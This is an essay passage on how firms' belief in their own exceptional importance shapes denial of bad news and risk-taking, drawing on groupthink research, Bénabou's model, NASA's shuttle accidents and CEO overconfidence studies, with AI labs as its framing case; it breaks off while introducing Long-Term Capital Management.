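# Firms that believe they are uniquely important: how the belief shapes risk-taking, and what it means for AI labs

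## What it means for a firm to believe it is exceptional

Exceptionalism in a company is its members' shared belief that the company is uniquely important, uniquely suited to its task, or rightly exempt from ordinary rules. It appears in founders' letters, charters, recruiting talks, and the stories staff tell newcomers. "The firm believes" is shorthand for conduct that outsiders can observe: leaders assert the belief in public, employees repeat it, and both cite it as a reason for their decisions.

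That last use matters most because a board that thinks its company is the only one able to do an urgent job may accept dangers it would refuse for an ordinary product, or turn away partners and inspectors it would otherwise welcome. To test whether boards behave this way, researchers first have to separate several beliefs that usually occur together.

### Importance, fitness and exemption

People who call their company exceptional may mean that its work matters more than other companies' work (importance), that it is better suited than others to do that work (fitness), or that ordinary rules do not suit it (exemption). Larry Page and Sergey Brin made all three claims in Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*, which they wrote to prospective shareholders when the search company went public in 2004. They called organizing the world's information "an unusually important task" and wrote that it should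 fall to "a company that is trustworthy and interested in the public good". They claimed exemption at the start of the letter, writing that "Google is not a conventional company."

Page and Brin also used these claims to argue for a special share structure. They reasoned that because Google's task was important, it had a responsibility to the world, which the structure would help it meet. New investors would share in the profits but have little say, because their shares carried one vote each while those of many existing holders carried ten. Page, Brin and their chief executive, Eric Schmidt, would control 37.6% of the votes, and executives and directors as a group would control 61.4%.

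The conclusion does not follow from importance and fitness alone, because a trustworthy company doing important work could still let its shareholders outvote its managers. Page and Brin supplied the missing premise, that outside pressure makes companies worse by tempting them to give up long-term opportunities for quarterly results. They also conceded that studies disagreed on whether such share structures hurt a company's share price. Their exemption was much milder than those some other companies have claimed. It was from stock market customs, not from any law, and they disclosed it in a legal filing that warned investors of "a potentially risky long term bet".

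A firm can also claim to be important without claiming that only it can do the job. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, says in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity," which is about as strong a claim of importance as a company can make. (A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests first.) But the Charter also promises that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A company that thought only it could do the job would not make that promise. OpenAI did insist in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge itself, so it claimed to be well suited to the job, but not to be the only company that was.

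OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later made a similar statement in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), writing that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone" and that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny". The first line denies that OpenAI alone is fit to secure a good future, and the second denies, at least in words, that it should be exempt from scrutiny. The principles do not include the promise to stop competing, although Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further.

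### The AI labs

OpenAI is one of the frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. It launched in December 2015 as a non-profit, with Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs, Greg Brockman as chief technology officer and Ilya Sutskever as research director (OpenAI, 2015). Its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", and it argued that it was suited to this because it had no need to make money. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, was founded in 2021. *What is Anthropic?* (Staley, 2026) describes its founders as former OpenAI executives, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. According to Built In's company profile, *Anthropic*, they left over what they saw as OpenAI's lack of commitment to safety and set up a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a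 stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. *Anthropic AI*, a page of research notes by Matuschak, quotes the company's stated goal in 2021 of research toward "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", which it would then deploy for people's benefit. The notes also quote a *Financial Times* report that traced the split to differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Google DeepMind is the oldest of the three. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, with the declared aim of solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it with its own Google Brain group in 2023.

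### Identity and mission

Every organization thinks it is different in some way, and management scholars regard this as normal. They use the term "organizational identity" for the members' answer to the question "Who are we as an organization?" Stuart Albert and David Whetten proposed the standard definition in 1985: whatever is central, enduring and distinctive about the organization. Foreman and Whetten, in *The Identity Paradox and an Expanded Framework of Organizational Identity*, add that an identity has two opposed functions. It places the organization in a familiar category, so that others know what to expect of it, and it distinguishes the organization from others in that category. For example, a hospital belongs to a familiar category but may also be the only locally owned public hospital in its region. Foreman and Whetten take the idea from the psychologist Marilynn Brewer, who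 argued that people want both to belong and to stand out, and prefer groups that allow some of each.

A firm that believes it is exceptional thinks it is better than other firms as well as different in this way, and it often thinks this permits it to do things they should not. A hospital that says "We are the only public hospital in the region" is describing a difference that anyone can check. If its managers say "We are the only people who should be trusted to run a hospital here," they are ranking themselves above everyone else who might run one.

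How long such a self-image lasts is disputed. Gioia, Schultz and Corley (2000), in *Organizational identity, image, and adaptive instability*, argue that identity is fluid because members' and outsiders' views of the organization keep altering each other, and that this instability helps organizations change. If they are right, a founding letter is weak evidence of what employees believe ten years later. Google seems to be a partial counterexample. A decade after the share sale, Fortune (2014) judged it the same company in some fundamental ways, with the founders still in control. The share structure may partly explain this continuity, since it kept the two people who wrote the self-description in charge.

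A mission-driven firm states a social purpose beyond profit and uses it to justify major decisions. Such a purpose can naturally lead to the importance claim, but it does not have to. Coca-Cola describes its purpose as refreshing the world, and people do not conclude that it should be exempt from rules. Steller and Schwitteck (2026), in *Purpose that binds?*, distinguish three roles that a purpose can play in managers' reasoning. It can be a strategic input, which managers keep only while it is profitable. It can be a constraint that rules out some actions, though other priorities may still decide the matter. Or it can be the reason the firm exists, in which case managers accept losses to preserve it. Outsiders can tell these roles apart only when the purpose costs the firm money.

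Steller and Schwitteck's example is Danone, the French food company, which had written its purpose into its legal form. In 2021, after weak results and pressure from activist investors, the board removed the chief executive, Emmanuel Faber. The company's priorities shifted, but its legal status stayed the same. The case shows why one can't tell from a charter's wording which of the three roles a purpose plays. But it is a single illustration in a philosophical argument, and a board can have many reasons for dismissing a chief executive, so it isn't evidence of how often financial pressure overrides a purpose.

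### The uniqueness paradox

When people are asked what makes their organization special, they tend to tell a story. In 1983 Joanne Martin, Martha Feldman, Mary Jo Hatch and Sim Sitkin pointed out that nearly identical stories circulate in many other organizations, which they called the uniqueness paradox. They identified seven types of story, which are about what happens when a powerful person breaks a rule, whether the big boss is human, whether a low-level employee can rise to the top, whether an employee will be fired, whether the organization will help an employee who has to move, how the boss will react to mistakes, and how the organization will deal with obstacles.

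Martin, in *Organizational Culture* (2002), gives three versions of the rule-breaking story. At IBM, the chairman, Thomas Watson Jr., approached a secure area with the wrong badge, and Lucille Burger, a 22-year-old guard, refused to let him in. Watson raised a hand to silence his entourage and waited while someone fetched the right badge. At another company, an assembly-line worker told the president that he could not come in without safety glasses. The president went red, got the glasses, and came back to compliment her on her guts. At Revlon, the cosmetics company, Charles Revson, its head, fired a new receptionist after she told him that nobody was allowed to take away the sign-in sheet.

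In each version of the story, a senior person breaks a rule, a junior person whose job is to enforce it objects, and the senior person either complies or refuses. Employees who tell the IBM version to prove that nobody there is above the rules are therefore citing evidence that people at other firms could cite too. The story may even be evidence for the opposite. According to *The Downsides of Stories* (University of Minnesota Libraries), the communication scholar Dennis Mumby observes that it is worth telling only because bosses usually do not have to follow the rules.

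Google's letter has a similar history. Page and Brin took its subtitle, "An Owner's Manual", from a document the investor Warren Buffett had written for Berkshire Hathaway's shareholders, and they noted that Berkshire and several newspaper companies already had similar share structures. Quartz's *The Google founders' 2004 IPO letter has imitators even today* reports that such letters then became standard at technology companies, including Facebook and the craft marketplace Etsy. The labs' founding statements also overlap, since each pairs very powerful AI with a benefit to people in general.

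Martin gives several reasons why people hold on to the belief anyway. Companies need a niche in the market and describe their products as distinctive, and people in individualist societies like to be special. Few employees know more than one or two other organizations from the inside, so they have little to compare their own with. Martin notes that many researchers also wrote uniqueness into their definitions of culture without checking it. Organizations may still differ. The stories have different endings, and it presumably mattered to a receptionist whether she worked for Watson or for Revson. But a member's sincere conviction that "there is nowhere like this" is very weak evidence for an outsider, and a claim to unique fitness needs support from comparable records across companies.

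### Organizational narcissism

Some scholars treat an inflated self-image as a kind of illness. *Organizational Narcissism* (Duchon and Burns, 2008) describes organizations that protect their identity through three behaviors. Self-aggrandizement is overestimating one's merits, importance or power. Entitlement is believing one has a right to succeed and to use other people to do so. Denial is being unable or refusing to acknowledge problems. The first two correspond roughly to the claims of importance, fitness and exemption. Denial instead keeps an organization from testing those claims against evidence.

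Duchon and Burns contrast the inflated organization, which they call a high self-esteem narcissist, with a reality-based one that knows both its strengths and its weaknesses. (They also describe a low self-esteem type, blind to its own strengths.)

| | Inflated organization | Reality-based organization |
|---|---|---|
| Success | "We deserve it" | "We can earn it" |
| Unwelcome data | Staff assume the data are wrong | Staff look for evidence against their own view |
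| Dissent | Colleagues shout it down | Managers seek it out |
| Risk | Managers bet the company | Managers weigh each risk |
| People near the top | Yes-men | Talented people |

Their inflated cases are Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which nearly collapsed in 1998. Their reality-based case is the clothing company Liz Claiborne. In 1984 human rights groups found that one of its contractors was using a Chinese mill that paid workers at most 61 cents an hour. The company acknowledged responsibility and cut ties with the contractor. When sales slumped in the early 1990s, its executives admitted that the product lines had gone stale and the company had grown complacent.

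The idea of a narcissistic organization faces two serious objections. The first is that narcissism is a trait of persons, and a company has no self-esteem to protect. The second is that the diagnosis is circular, because Duchon and Burns infer an organization's anxieties from the same conduct that the anxieties are supposed to explain. Foreman and Whetten defend the general practice of borrowing concepts from individual psychology because society treats organizations as single actors and holds them accountable as such. That argument works reasonably well for identity, which any accountable actor needs, but much less well for narcissism, since an actor can be accountable without having a fragile ego.

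The other objection is hindsight. The companies that Duchon and Burns analyze as extreme cases all ended badly, and most of the details come from the popular press, including a book about Enron written after the collapse. An author who knows that a company failed is likely to find arrogance in its earlier years. The article also makes the outcomes look tidier than they were. Duchon and Burns write that Salomon Brothers, their example of low self-esteem, ceased to be independent in 1991, but it lasted until Travelers bought its parent in 1997. Liz Claiborne, their healthy case, sold its own name to J.C. Penney in 2011 after years of losses. Google's letter, with its claims of uniqueness and talk of changing the world, would score high on self-aggrandizement, yet the company prospered. Duchon and Burns also accept that every organization is narcissistic in a sense, but they give no threshold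 at which ordinary narcissism becomes extreme.

The term "organizational narcissism" can still describe how a company behaves, without any claim about egos or anxieties. An observer can record what managers did when a report contradicted their plan, what happened to the employee who brought it, and whether the company claims privileges it would deny to a competitor. The observer can do this before anyone knows how the company will fare, and can ask the same questions about companies that did well. Researchers can then investigate whether this pattern of behavior leads to harm.

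## How a shared belief in the firm survives bad news

A company that thinks too highly of itself may go on doing so even after a product fails or an engineer reports a fault. The best-known explanation of why some groups don't learn from bad news is groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for the way members of a cohesive group drift into agreement instead of testing their beliefs. Janis, who introduced the idea in 1971, studied decisions by American leaders that had ended badly, including the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He compared them with two that had gone well, the Marshall Plan and the later stage of the Cuban missile crisis.

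Janis drew eight symptoms from these cases. Two are beliefs about the group itself and come closest to exceptionalism. Members with an illusion of invulnerability feel that nothing serious can go wrong for them, which is an extreme version of the claim to be uniquely fit. Members who believe in the group's inherent morality take it for granted that whatever they do is right, so ordinary rules look unnecessary. The other six symptoms help keep contrary evidence away. Members explain warnings away together (collective rationalization) and stereotype their opponents. They press dissenters to conform, keep their own doubts quiet (self-censorship), and mistake the silence for unanimity. A few act as "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information.

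### What tests of groupthink found

Janis thought that cohesion, the members' attachment to the group, was the most important cause, but later researchers found little support for this. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed eleven laboratory studies. In some, experimenters created cohesive groups by putting friends together or by telling members that their personalities matched. The cohesive groups mostly decided no worse than the others, and in three studies their members censored themselves less, perhaps because people find it easier to disagree with friends. Esser also cites a pooled analysis of nine studies by Mullen and colleagues, which suggested that cohesion may harm decisions in large groups when it comes from members liking each other, but not when it comes from pride in the group or commitment to the task. Exceptionalism is a kind of group pride, so this result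 weakens the case for blaming it.

The evidence on leadership is better. In several experiments, groups whose leader pushed a particular view considered fewer facts or solutions than groups with a neutral leader. When the leader announced a preference early, groups tended to adopt it, although members privately agreed with it less. Orderly procedures and accountability seem to help. In one study, groups that had to answer for their decision found it harder to agree and took less risk. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten historical decisions, where faults in structure and procedure predicted groupthink but cohesion did not. Tetlock had earlier compared the public statements of leaders in Janis's cases. Those who made the bad decisions spoke more favorably of their own group than those who made the good ones, but no more harshly of their opponents.

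The evidence for groupthink as a complete theory is weaker. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, describes an experiment in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions. Two held up, and seven came out significantly in the opposite direction. Janis said that practically all the symptoms must be present, along with their causes and consequences, before anyone diagnoses groupthink. Aldag complains that many people now use the word for whatever happened before a bad decision, which makes it true by definition that groupthink precedes bad decisions. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, counts 24 variables in the theory and finds that researchers had adequately tested only a few of them in almost 40 years. Janis's list of eight symptoms still helps an observer know what to look for, but there is no good evidence that the symptoms occur together or that a close-knit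 staff produces them.

### A model of collective denial

In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou asks when everyone in a team will ignore bad news they have all seen, even though nobody presses anyone else to ignore it. He starts from experiments showing that people resist bad news about themselves. When participants received several rounds of information about how their IQ ranked against others', they adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news, and a significant fraction paid to avoid learning their exact score.

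People do the same for groups. Cacault and Grieder (2015), in *We Are The Champions!*, assigned participants to groups at random and asked them how well the other members of their group had done on an intelligence test. Participants overrated their group. They also gave good news about it more weight than bad, so their beliefs approached the truth slowly. Employees who have chosen their firm and spent years in it may well be more biased than people assigned to a group at random.

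Bénabou's model has three stages. First, the members of a team see a signal that their project is in a good or a bad state. Each of them either accepts the signal or censors it, by ignoring it, explaining it away or forgetting it. Each then decides whether to work, and feels hope or dread while waiting for the result. Finally, each member receives a payoff:

payoff = θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others]

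Here θ (theta) is the value of the project, and effort is either 0 or 1. The weight 1 − α measures how much a member's outcome depends on colleagues. After bad news, θ may be negative, so further work does damage, as when a bank keeps buying bad mortgages.

Hope and dread are the reason anyone censors the signal. A member who accepts bad news can stop working on a poor project but has to live with the dread. One who censors it enjoys some hope for a while and pays for it with misdirected work. Which is more attractive depends on what the colleagues' denial does to the member. Suppose that the weight on others' effort is 0.8 and that working costs each person 1. A realist, who has accepted the bad news and stopped work, then expects the following:

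| Project's value in the bad state | Colleagues are realists and stop work | Colleagues are in denial and carry on |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | −8 |
| +2 | 0 | +1.6 |

When the value is −10, a realist surrounded by other realists expects nothing worse than zero, because nobody is doing any damage, but a realist surrounded by deniers expects 0.8 × −10 = −8 and can do nothing about it. This makes the truth painful to know, so realists are more tempted to join the deniers, and each one who does makes the truth worse for the remaining realists. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

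When the value is +2, the project still benefits the group, but a member's own work would bring that member only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, too little to justify the effort. Colleagues who overlook the bad news keep working, which gives the realist 1.6. The news is easier to accept here, so denial tends to fade. Bénabou calls this kind of useful optimism group morale, to distinguish it from groupthink, and gives a sports team as an example.

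Denial that spreads in this way can produce opposite cultures in two otherwise identical firms. Suppose the project is worth 20 in the good state, which has an 80% chance, and −10 in the bad one, and that a unit of hope or dread matters 0.14 times as much as a unit of actual payoff. Censoring bad news leaves a member 3 worse off in either firm, 1 from the work and 2 from the damage it does to the member's own payoff.

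- In a firm where people usually face facts, someone who remembers good news trusts the memory and expects 20, while a realist who knows the news is bad expects 0. The extra hope is worth 20 × 0.14 = 2.8. That is less than 3, so people go on facing facts.
- In a firm where everyone censors bad news, members know that their memory of good news may be false, so they expect only the average of 14. But a realist there expects −8. The difference is 22, which is worth 3.08, so denial pays and continues.

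A firm that believes it is exceptional is probably more prone to collective denial. Bénabou shows that such denial is easier to sustain when success would be more valuable or when members thought it more likely to begin with. He does not discuss exceptionalism, but believing in the firm's importance plausibly raises how much members value success, and believing in its fitness raises how likely they think success is. He expects the most trouble in ventures with new and complex technology that usually pay off but occasionally end in disaster. Denial also spreads more easily when people can't leave without a loss, because they have put years into specialized skills or hold their pension in company shares. In his slides for *Groupthink*, Bénabou adds people who have staked their reputation on an idea, such as economists committed to the view that markets are efficient. Optimism may help a startup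 while little is at stake but harm it once it has grown and takes larger risks.

### Why subordinates take their beliefs from leaders

Bénabou extends the model to a manager and a worker. If the manager persists with a failing plan, the worker may lose their job, but if the worker tries too hard on a failing plan, the manager loses little. The truth is therefore much harder for the worker to bear when the manager denies it, while the worker's attitude makes little difference to the manager. So over a wide range of conditions, the worker adopts the manager's outlook, ignoring bad news if the manager is in denial and facing it if the manager is realistic.

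In this account subordinates share their leader's belief, whereas in the experiments on pushy leaders, members went along while privately agreeing less. Esser reports that Clark McCauley re-examined Janis's historical cases and found that advisers merely complied over the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam but were convinced in four other decisions. An anonymous reporting line helps only when employees have doubts they are afraid to voice, so it does not help when they share the leader's belief.

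Bénabou's evidence that employees can be sincere comes mostly from finance. Before the 2008 crisis, managers who worked in mortgage securities were more likely to buy a home at the peak of the housing bubble than lawyers and analysts in other fields. They would hardly have bought then if they had known that prices were about to fall. At Enron, employees' pension portfolios were on average 58% company stock, and most employees never moved out of it, although they could have at nearly any point. These facts fit the model but don't rule out other explanations, such as loyalty or inertia. Bénabou acknowledged that no one had yet formally studied this kind of wishful thinking at the level of a whole firm.

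### Why a firm should protect dissent in advance

Suppose someone in the firm that censors bad news keeps bringing it up after everyone has committed their effort. The others can't take that effort back, so hearing the news would only take away their hope, and they would rather not listen. Bénabou calls this the curse of Cassandra, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed.

Before any news arrives, the same people would want to protect the dissenter. In the example above, members of the denying firm expect 14 whatever the news, because they can never fully trust good news. Members of the realist firm expect 20 after good news and 0 after bad, which averages 16. Denial therefore gives people less hope on average, and it also leaves them working on a project that loses 10. Bénabou concludes that organizations should commit in advance to safeguards such as devil's advocates or whistleblower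 protection. These commitments make censorship less tempting, because everyone knows the bad news will probably resurface.

This argument assumes that people know they tend to deceive themselves. People who don't know this trust all their good news, so denying bad news does less to undermine their hope, and they see less reason to protect dissenters. A firm that prides itself on seeing clearly may therefore be slow to understand why it needs a dissenter.

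### Challenger and Columbia

NASA is the American space agency, not a technology firm, but official inquiries have documented its handling of bad news in unusual detail. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past an O-ring, a rubber seal in a joint of one of the booster rockets. In 2003 seven more astronauts died when the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the shuttle's wing.

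The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission on Challenger, collected estimates of how often a flight would end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. Working engineers estimated roughly 1 in 100, and managers 1 in 100,000. Bénabou's 2008 draft of *Groupthink* opens with the passage in which Feynman explained that, at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Feynman asked what caused management's "fantastic faith in the machinery". The loss of Columbia brought the total to two shuttles in 113 flights, or about one in 57, so even the engineers' estimate may have been optimistic.

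The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed this faith to what she calls the normalization of deviance. As an essay in *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* summarizes it, people gradually redefine as normal what they once treated as an anomaly. The O-rings did not behave as the design required, but each safe return made the fault look more tolerable, until managers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, regarded it as an acceptable risk. Neither organization tested the joint well enough to find out what was wrong. The same thing happened with the foam, which had struck shuttles on earlier flights without causing a disaster. Vaughan adds that information got lost between the layers of NASA's administration, a problem she calls structural secrecy.

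In Bénabou's model, people notice that the news is bad and avoid thinking about it because it hurts. Vaughan instead describes people who gradually stop seeing the news as bad, which can happen without any wishful thinking. A devil's advocate could help against avoidance, but might come to share the new standard along with everyone else. To prevent that gradual shift, it would probably help more to write down a limit before the first flight and forbid anyone to relax it without new tests.

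According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA had come to rely on past success as a substitute for sound engineering. An independent team had already told NASA in 1999 that the shuttle program was using previous success to justify accepting more risk. Even after the accident, officials told the board in one briefing after another that the long history of foam strikes had not compromised safety, and the board concluded that "NASA remained in denial".

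The board traced part of this attitude to the moon landings. It took the phrase "perfect place" from Garry Brewer, a professor of organizational behavior who had described NASA's idealized image of itself in 1989. The board found that this image had outlived the Apollo program, and that after Challenger NASA's people tried to preserve the belief that only their agency could run human space flight. Managers defending that belief became unable to accept criticism and rejected the advice of many outside panels. The belief was a nearly pure claim of unique fitness, and it was false, since the Soviet Union had put a person in space before the United States did. The board noted that NASA's staff accepted the Russians' skill only grudgingly, after they began working closely with them in the 1990s.

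Brewer wrote 14 years before the Columbia accident and the independent team four years before it, so neither could have inferred arrogance from that accident. The evidence on Challenger is more disputed. Esser describes two analyses that drew mainly on the same commission report. Moorhead and colleagues found all eight of Janis's symptoms of groupthink, while Esser's earlier study found only five. The three it did not find included the illusion of invulnerability and the belief in inherent morality. The board's account is also not fully independent of Vaughan's theory, because she wrote most of one chapter of its report.

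NASA tried to protect dissent after Challenger but did not go far enough. The presidential commission had asked for a safety office with direct authority across the agency and independence from the programs it watched. NASA set up an office at headquarters without that direct authority, and the safety staff at its field centers still got most of their funding from the activities they were supposed to oversee. During Columbia's last flight, the engineers assessing the foam strike had little direct connection to the managers in charge of the mission. The board considered this the most compelling reason communication between them was so poor.

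### Money and deadlines

NASA was also short of money and time, and a skeptic could attribute both accidents to those shortages. Before Challenger, a rising number of flights had compressed training schedules and made spare parts scarce. In the decade before Columbia, the shuttle program's budget and workforce both shrank by more than 40%. In 2001 the White House in effect put NASA on probation over the cost of the International Space Station, and NASA set February 2004 as the launch date for the part that would complete the station's core. A delay to almost any shuttle flight could threaten that date, so managers had a reason to treat foam as harmless, whatever they thought of their agency. An official who needs money from Congress also has a reason to quote a very low failure rate without believing it.

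The Columbia board listed tight resources, schedule pressure and reliance on past success among the organizational causes, without ranking them. It said there was no straightforward answer to whether the budget limits had threatened safety. In his draft, Bénabou argues that bad incentives alone can't explain such disasters, because overoptimism and gambling with other people's money or lives usually occur together. His strongest evidence, that people in finance lost their own savings, does not apply to NASA's managers, who were not aboard the shuttle.

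Still, the two explanations fit together fairly well. Deadlines gave managers a motive to believe that the shuttle was safe, and the agency's record and reputation gave them grounds. NASA's self-image probably also made the pressure worse. An agency that is proud of doing the seemingly impossible will find it hard to tell the White House that a date is unrealistic. NASA's leaders dismissed suggestions that the February 2004 deadline would be difficult to meet.

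## How belief in superior skill leads to larger bets

NASA's managers took each safe return as a sign that the next flight would be safe too. In business, the same inference can also lead to larger bets. A firm that has done well credits its own skill, commits more money to its next venture, and keeps less in reserve in case it is wrong.

Suppose a trader makes even-money bets and really does win 60% of them. The trader wins 14 of the first 20, a result that about a quarter of such traders would match or beat, and concludes that the true rate is 70%. Under the Kelly criterion, a standard rule for making money grow as fast as possible, the trader should stake a share of their money equal to 2p − 1 on each bet, where p is the chance of winning. The right stake is therefore 20%, but this trader stakes 40%. In the long run, the money would grow by about 2% per bet at 20% but slowly shrinks at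 40%, so a trader with real skill can lose money by overestimating their win rate by ten percentage points.

### Entering a crowded market

The economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested whether people bet more when they think their skill will count. Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, had groups of 12 to 16 people decide, without talking to each other, whether to enter a market. Each market had room for a fixed number of winners, between two and eight. The winners shared $50, with more for those ranked higher, and every other entrant lost $10. Anyone who stayed out got nothing. Once the market was full, the entrants' combined profit was therefore:

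total profit = $50 − $10 × (entrants − places for winners)

With room for four winners, nine entrants would break even as a group, and each further entrant would cost the group $10.

Chance decided the ranking in half of the rounds, and in the other half it depended on how well the players did on puzzles or a trivia quiz, which they took after making all their decisions. More people entered when skill counted, so the entrants earned less in total. Since the same people played both kinds of round, a general taste for gambling can't explain the difference. The players also guessed how many others would enter, and their guesses were too accurate for them to have simply overlooked the competition. Many seem to have expected to do well themselves while expecting the typical entrant to do badly.

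For half of the sessions, Camerer and Lovallo had told people when recruiting them that skill at trivia would affect their earnings. In those sessions, skill drew even more extra entrants, and the entrants as a group usually lost money. People who thought they were good at trivia had volunteered, but they did not allow enough for their rivals having volunteered for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo called this reference group neglect. A founder who is cleverer than most people can make the same mistake by overlooking that the other founders are too. In a survey of 2,994 entrepreneurs from the 1980s, 81% put their own chances of success at 70% or better, but only 39% said the same of any business like theirs.

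It is less clear that overconfidence causes the extra entry. Grieco and Hogarth argue that people like uncertain bets in areas where they feel competent, even if they do not overrate their chances, and their experiment supported this. It also found reference group neglect, though, so that part of the result looks solid. In later experiments, too many people entered contests on easy tasks and too few on hard ones, so it is risky to extend the finding to a technology that everyone finds hard.

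### Chief executives who bet on themselves

In *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, Malmendier and Tate (2007) studied chief executives at 394 large American firms from 1980 to 1994 and inferred their confidence from how long they kept their stock options. These options, which were part of their pay, gave them the right to buy the firm's shares at a fixed price, usually for ten years. Most of a chief executive's wealth already depends on the firm, so a cautious one cashes in the options once the share price has risen far enough. Malmendier and Tate classified chief executives as overconfident if they had ever kept an option until its final year even though the shares were already at least 40% above the fixed price. On average, these executives lost money by waiting.

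The overconfident chief executives made at least one acquisition in 16% of their years in office, compared with 11% for the others, and their odds of making one were 65% higher. Investors also liked their deals less, and the buyer's shares fell by an average of 0.90% over the three days around an announcement, compared with 0.12% for the other chief executives' deals. Wayne Huizenga of the video rental chain Blockbuster, who held some options to the end of their term, made seven acquisitions in seven years. J. Willard Marriott of the hotel company Marriott never held an option that long and made no acquisitions in fifteen years.

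An option is only worth holding if the share price has gone up, so the measure might just pick out successful firms. Malmendier and Tate therefore repeated the comparison using only chief executives whose shares had risen by at least 67% since they received their options. Those who still held their options with five years left again had higher odds of buying other companies, this time by 62%. So at least in this group, belief in the firm predicted acquisitions over and above a past rise in the share price.

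Malmendier and Tate considered several other explanations. Executives with good private information would also keep their options, but they should have profited from waiting. Those who only wanted to run a larger company would have known that their deals were poor and sold their own shares early. A taste for risk fits less well with the preference, among executives who kept their options, for buying companies in other industries and paying in cash. The results also held when Malmendier and Tate instead measured overconfidence by how often the business press called an executive "confident" or "optimistic". Still, some executives may have kept options to delay a tax bill, and less able ones might both hold options too long and choose acquisitions badly.

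### Narcissism and volatile results

Chatterjee and Hambrick's *It's All about Me* (2007) examined narcissism instead, in 111 chief executives in the computer hardware and software industries. Few chief executives will take a personality test, so the study used public evidence. It scored how prominent each chief executive's photograph was in the annual report, how prominently press releases featured them, how often they said "I" or "me" in interviews, and how much more they earned than the next-best-paid executive.

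According to the American Management Association's summary of the results, the more narcissistic chief executives changed strategy more often and made more and bigger acquisitions. Their firms' profits also had higher highs and lower lows than the industry average. But Chatterjee and Hambrick found that these firms did no better or worse than others on average. That is roughly what one would expect if narcissism led people to place larger bets but didn't improve their choice of bets.

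In a later paper, Chatterjee and Hambrick (2011) argued that executives infer their own ability from cues such as recent results and public praise, and that favorable cues make them bolder. They found that highly narcissistic chief executives responded less than others to their firm's recent performance and more to praise. If so, poor results may not make such a leader much more cautious while the press still praises them.

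### What the meta-analyses found

Research that pools many earlier studies has found that overconfident chief executives tend to run slightly better-performing firms, which suggests that overconfidence doesn't lead only to bad bets. *CEO overconfidence and firm performance* (Miao, Coombs and colleagues, 2023) combined 50 samples and found a correlation of 0.13 between overconfidence and performance, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With Malmendier and Tate's original measure of overconfidence, the correlation was only 0.07. Results varied a great deal between studies, and the estimated range for the underlying relationship ran from slightly negative to 0.32. *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained* (2022), which drew on 199 studies, also found that overconfidence helped on average, partly because overconfident chief executives took more strategic risks.

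These averages are evidence against the idea that confidence is simply dangerous. Many large firms may be too cautious, and a leader who overrates the odds of success could bring them closer to the right amount of risk. But success also makes people confident, which may explain part of the correlation. Average profits are also a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters, and they exclude losses that fall on outsiders. Only two of Miao and colleagues' samples came from industries they classed as high-technology, and in those the correlation was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

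The evidence on narcissism is weaker. Honsová et al. pooled 124 studies and found that the relationship between executives' narcissism and performance depended on how narcissism was measured. The relationship was weak or even negative when executives described themselves, and small but positive when other people rated them. Indirect signs, such as the size of a signature, gave inconsistent results and may not measure narcissism at all. This casts some doubt on Chatterjee and Hambrick's findings, which relied on indirect signs.

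### A leader is not a firm

None of these measures shows what a firm's other employees believe. Employees can doubt a boastful chief executive's claims, or believe that nobody else is fit to do their work even when their chief executive is modest. In *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface*, Junge et al. (2024) therefore distinguish the chief executive from the top management team and study how one affects the other.

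Malmendier and Tate's strictest tests are even less informative about a shared belief, because they compare different chief executives of the same firm. At Colgate-Palmolive, Keith Crane held no stock option to the end of its term and made no acquisitions in four years. His successor, Reuben Mark, held some to the end and made four acquisitions in eleven years. Such comparisons deliberately remove whatever stays constant at a firm, which would include a lasting belief in its own importance.

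A leader's confidence can still spread to subordinates, as denial does in Bénabou's model. Boards have to approve large risks, and Fortune (2024) describes research on how narcissistic chief executives win that approval, partly by filling the board with people who admire or agree with them. But to show that a whole firm overrates its skill, a researcher would need evidence about many people in it, such as how they spoke in meetings and where they put their own savings.

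### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) is a closer example of a shared belief, because a group of partners ran it. It was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy people and institutions. Its partners claimed no social mission, unlike the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who promised to give a fortune away. They were confident because of their skill, and some of that confidence was justified. John Meriwether, a star bond trader from Salomon Brothers, founded the fund in 1994, and the partners included Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1997.

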